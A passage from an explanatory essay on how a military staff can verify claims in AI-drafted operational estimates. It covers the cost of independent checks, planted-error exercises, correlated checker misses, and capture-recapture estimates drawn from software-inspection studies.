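| Calculate by hand from the convoy log | 20 | Nothing, if the log is separate | Yes |
| Have two soldiers drive the road and back | 480 | Nothing | Yes |

If an officer has to find the convoy log, work out the speeds and add up the times to check a sentence, the AI has saved only the work of writing it.

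If every claim in the hypothetical 120-claim draft took 20 minutes to check this way, the staff would need 40 officer-hours. Six sections sharing the work equally would take six hours and 40 minutes, more than double the three hours of elapsed time that machine drafting saved at Fort Leavenworth. Checking every claim with full independence therefore makes little sense, and a staff that needs to do so should write the estimate itself.

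A staff can reserve fully independent checks for the claims that could change the commander's decision. For each important claim, an officer asks how wrong it could be before the commander would choose differently. If the brigade has twice the fuel it needs, a 20% error in the fuel estimate would not change the decision. But if the brigade is expected to reach the river only 30 minutes before the enemy, a 45-minute error in the march time could lose the battle. People should choose which claims to check this way, because a model that missed a danger when drafting the estimate may miss it again when listing the claims to check.

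Suppose the staff picks ten such claims and checks a random 11 of the other 110 in the same way. At 20 minutes each, these 21 claims add 420 minutes to the 480 minutes for the ordinary section checks. The total is 15 officer-hours, or two and a half hours of elapsed time if the sections share the work equally.

The random sample does little to protect the current plan. If two wrong claims remain among the 110, a sample of 11 has only about a one-in-five chance of including either. The sample is mainly useful for measuring how well the sections check. Over 20 drafts, it would cover 220 claims and, at that rate, turn up about four errors that the sections had passed. The staff should draw the sample after the sections have finished, so that they can't tell which claims will get a second look. It should then tell each section what it missed, since people who expect feedback tend to check more.

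### Planting errors

A staff can measure its checks more directly by planting errors. In an exercise, an officer who won't check the draft changes 40 correct claims into false ones and lists the changes. The sections check the draft as usual, and the officer counts how many planted errors each section missed and how many every section missed.

Suppose two checkers each miss eight of the 40 errors, a miss rate of 20%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss one or two of the same errors. If they both miss the same six, their misses correlate at 0.69, and by the formula given earlier they count as only 1.2 independent checks. The chief of staff would learn from this overlap that the second checker adds little, which he or she could not learn from either checker's score alone.

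Even if at least one checker catches each of the 40 planted errors, the true rate at which both miss an error could be as high as 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the staff would need about 300 planted errors, none of them missed by both checkers. A single headquarters is unlikely to manage that, but a school or central office could pool results from many exercises.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Officers who invent mistakes may choose obvious ones, such as a unit that doesn't exist, so it would be better to reuse errors that models have made in earlier drafts. Some should be omissions, such as a missing paragraph on risk. To test for a shared source, the officer should plant the error in the road table rather than the draft. If the draft, the running estimates and the wargame all use the false speed and nobody objects, they depend on that table.

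Planted errors are dangerous in a real operation, because one that the checkers miss could reach the troops. The officer should use them only in exercises or on a copy of the draft that the staff will not publish.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Another method, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers began using it for document inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Each inspector's search for errors takes the place of a catch.

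Suppose one checker finds a errors, another finds b, and c errors are on both lists. If the checkers work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the first checker should have found the same share of the second checker's errors as of all errors. That gives c / b = a / N, where N is the total number of errors, and therefore:

N = a × b / c

If a draft has 40 errors and two independent checkers each find 24 (60%), on average they will have 14.4 (60% of 24) in common. The formula gives 24 × 24 / 14.4 = 40, the correct total. Together the checkers have found 33.6 different errors, so about six remain.

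Now suppose that ten of the 40 errors come from the shared road table and neither checker can see them. Each checker finds 24 of the other 30, or 80%, and 19.2 of these appear on both lists. The formula gives 24 × 24 / 19.2 = 30, which omits the ten errors from the road table. The checkers have found 28.8 different errors, so the staff would conclude that about one remains when the true number is about 11. The shared cause makes the lists overlap more, which lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

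Software inspections show the same tendency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. These versions generally estimated too few errors and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. But no version can count an error that nobody can find, because it appears on none of the inspectors' lists.

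*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method undercounts errors, and proposes correcting the result with a factor based on experience. A staff could derive such a factor from planted errors, if those errors included the kinds that its checkers tend to miss together.

The formula also fails when the checkers look for different things. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to documents written with AI, but the two reviewers found no errors in common. Because the formula divides by the number of shared errors, it gave no estimate. The same would happen if the G-4 checked only fuel claims and the G-3 only march times. A staff can use capture-recapture only when both people check the same claims, which duplicates work.

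In N-fold inspection, a method used in software development, several separate teams examine the same document and a moderator merges their lists of faults. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted a known number of faults in a requirements document and gave it to nine independent teams. In N-fold inspections of this kind, one team of three found 35% of the faults, and nine teams together found up to 78%. If the teams' misses had been independent, nine teams would have found about 98%. Some faults were evidently hard for every team to find, even though the teams worked separately.

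Errors that every checker misses can be found only by comparing the estimate with what was true. Commanders in the field often learn the truth late or never, but a simulated exercise already has a record of where each unit was, how much fuel it had and when it arrived. After the exercise, an officer could compare each claim in the published order with that record. For the river crossing, the record would show the brigade arriving at 0945.
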